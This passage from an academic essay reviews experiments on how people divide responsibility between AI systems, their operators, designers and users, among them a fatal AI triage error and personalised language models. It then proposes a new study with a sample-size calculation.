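Legal and ethical writers often distinguish between a person who must approve each decision (in the loop) and one who watches and can step in (on the loop). Ordinary people may not care much about the difference. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, describes two experiments in which 780 people read about an AI triage tool that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died. Participants judged the responsibility of the tool, the nurse who operated it, the hospital's IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

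In the first experiment, participants judged the nurse almost identically whether she had to approve the decision or could only step in. Their judgments of her changed sharply when she had no role once the system was running, presumably because she could no longer have saved the patient. Their judgments of the IT staff and the board also changed in that case, though less, and their judgments of the tool stayed much the same throughout.

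The second experiment varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it did not, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, although the effect explained only about 2% to 3% of the variation in their ratings. Their judgments of the nurse showed no detectable difference. As Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict, people noticed that those in charge had supplied a badly designed system but did not excuse the person who had to use it. The public might therefore have little sympathy for the duty officer even if the hospital admitted that it had never tested the ranking.

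People can blame an AI and still blame a human much more. In one set of stories in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants gave the human an average blame rating of about 94 and the AI about 25. The ratings may depend partly on whom the researchers allow people to blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tests this by comparing how mock jurors divide fault before and after the AI is removed from the list of parties they can blame.

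Mentioning a machine's makers can also change how people judge what it does. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave each of 1,002 US adults one of four versions of a story about a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it towards a fifth.

| Who or what participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
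| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that company engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The robot does the same thing in the second and third versions, but approval fell by about nine points when participants read that engineers had programmed it. Chen and Xie suggest that participants may have objected to turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or thought that nobody should give such a choice to a machine. The first explanation fits Thoma's argument that a maker chooses a policy for many emergencies at once, though Thoma's point about numbers would favour saving the four.

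The difference was modest, and for permissibility, the comparison between the robot alone and its engineers narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Chen and Xie asked about permissibility rather than blame, and a person can think an act was wrong without blaming anyone much for it. They also didn't say whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on examples. The public might hold a company less responsible if it trained its robot to copy a medic than if it wrote "prefer soldiers" into the software, even if the two systems ranked everyone identically.

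The most direct evidence about copying comes from *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked 1,802 people in four countries to judge a writer called Robin for publishing a blog post after a quick skim. Robin had written it without AI, with a standard language model or with a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table shows how much the ratings changed when Robin used the personalised model instead of the standard one.

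| Country | Change in credit for a helpful post | Change in blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +14.3 | +1.8 |
| United States | +17.6 | −2.7 |
| China | +5.1 | +5.3 |
| Singapore | +17.6 | +3.7 |

The increases in credit were significant everywhere except China. Personalisation significantly changed blame only in China, and that result disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' experience of AI and attitudes towards it. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty*, a later study of paintings, also found that personalisation increased credit.

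Earp and colleagues had predicted this pattern. Robin's earlier effort seems to earn some credit when a personalised model draws on it, but publishing disinformation after a quick skim is careless whichever model wrote it. By the same reasoning, the landlord was careless to delegate.

But the study could easily have missed a small effect. Each British and American group that judged a harmful post had about 77 people, and their ratings typically varied by about 17 points. With those numbers, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. The results also don't show how people would judge the medic. Robin chose the model, saw the post and published it, and the medic did none of these things.

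### An experiment with a copy of a named person

Liu and colleagues used copies of real people but studied relationships rather than harm. In the blame experiments, no researchers both told observers that a machine had copied a particular person without asking her and varied whether she would have made the same decision. Researchers could test this using real decisions with small stakes.

Several dozen volunteers would each decide a hundred times which of two strangers should receive a $10 bonus, and the researchers would fit a stand-in to each volunteer's choices. Every volunteer would consent to this use of their records and first name in research, but the researchers would ask only a randomly chosen half to authorise the stand-in to decide for them in a later round. Before that round, all the volunteers would make its decisions themselves and seal their answers, so the researchers could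 later check which of the stand-in's decisions matched the volunteer's own.

Other participants would play the duty officer. Some could choose whether to follow the stand-in, and the researchers would require the rest either to follow it or to decide alone. Comparing the two groups that had no choice would show whether delegating makes people feel less responsible, or whether people who already feel less responsible are keener to delegate.

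Observers, including strangers who had lost the bonus, would then learn the volunteer's name, whether she had authorised the stand-in and what her sealed answer was. They would answer four questions about her:

- Does the decision show what kind of person she is?
- Does she owe the stranger an explanation?
- Does she deserve a penalty, which the observer could impose by cutting her pay?
- Should she compensate the stranger?

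These questions correspond to attributability, answerability, accountability and liability, which most existing studies combine in a single rating. Observers would answer them about both the person who followed the stand-in and the researchers who built it. Each party would have a separate scale because, on Kiener's view, there is no fixed total of responsibility to divide. Half of the observers would also have the option of blaming the stand-in itself.

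The experiment would have to be larger than most of its predecessors. If ratings vary by 17 points, as they did for Robin, the number of observers needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 17² / 5² ≈ 181

A study of all four combinations of match and permission would therefore need about 725 observers. Testing whether a match matters more when the volunteer gave permission would take roughly twice as many.

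Losing $10 is much less serious than dying before a surgeon arrives, so the size of the effects might not carry over to a hospital. Some volunteers would refuse permission, and those who agreed might differ from those nobody asked. But the most useful comparison is among the volunteers nobody asked. If observers blame them equally whether or not their sealed answers match, most people probably don't accept the argument from expressed values. If a match increases the blame, a medic whose name appears on a triage product could face undeserved public anger over rankings she never made.
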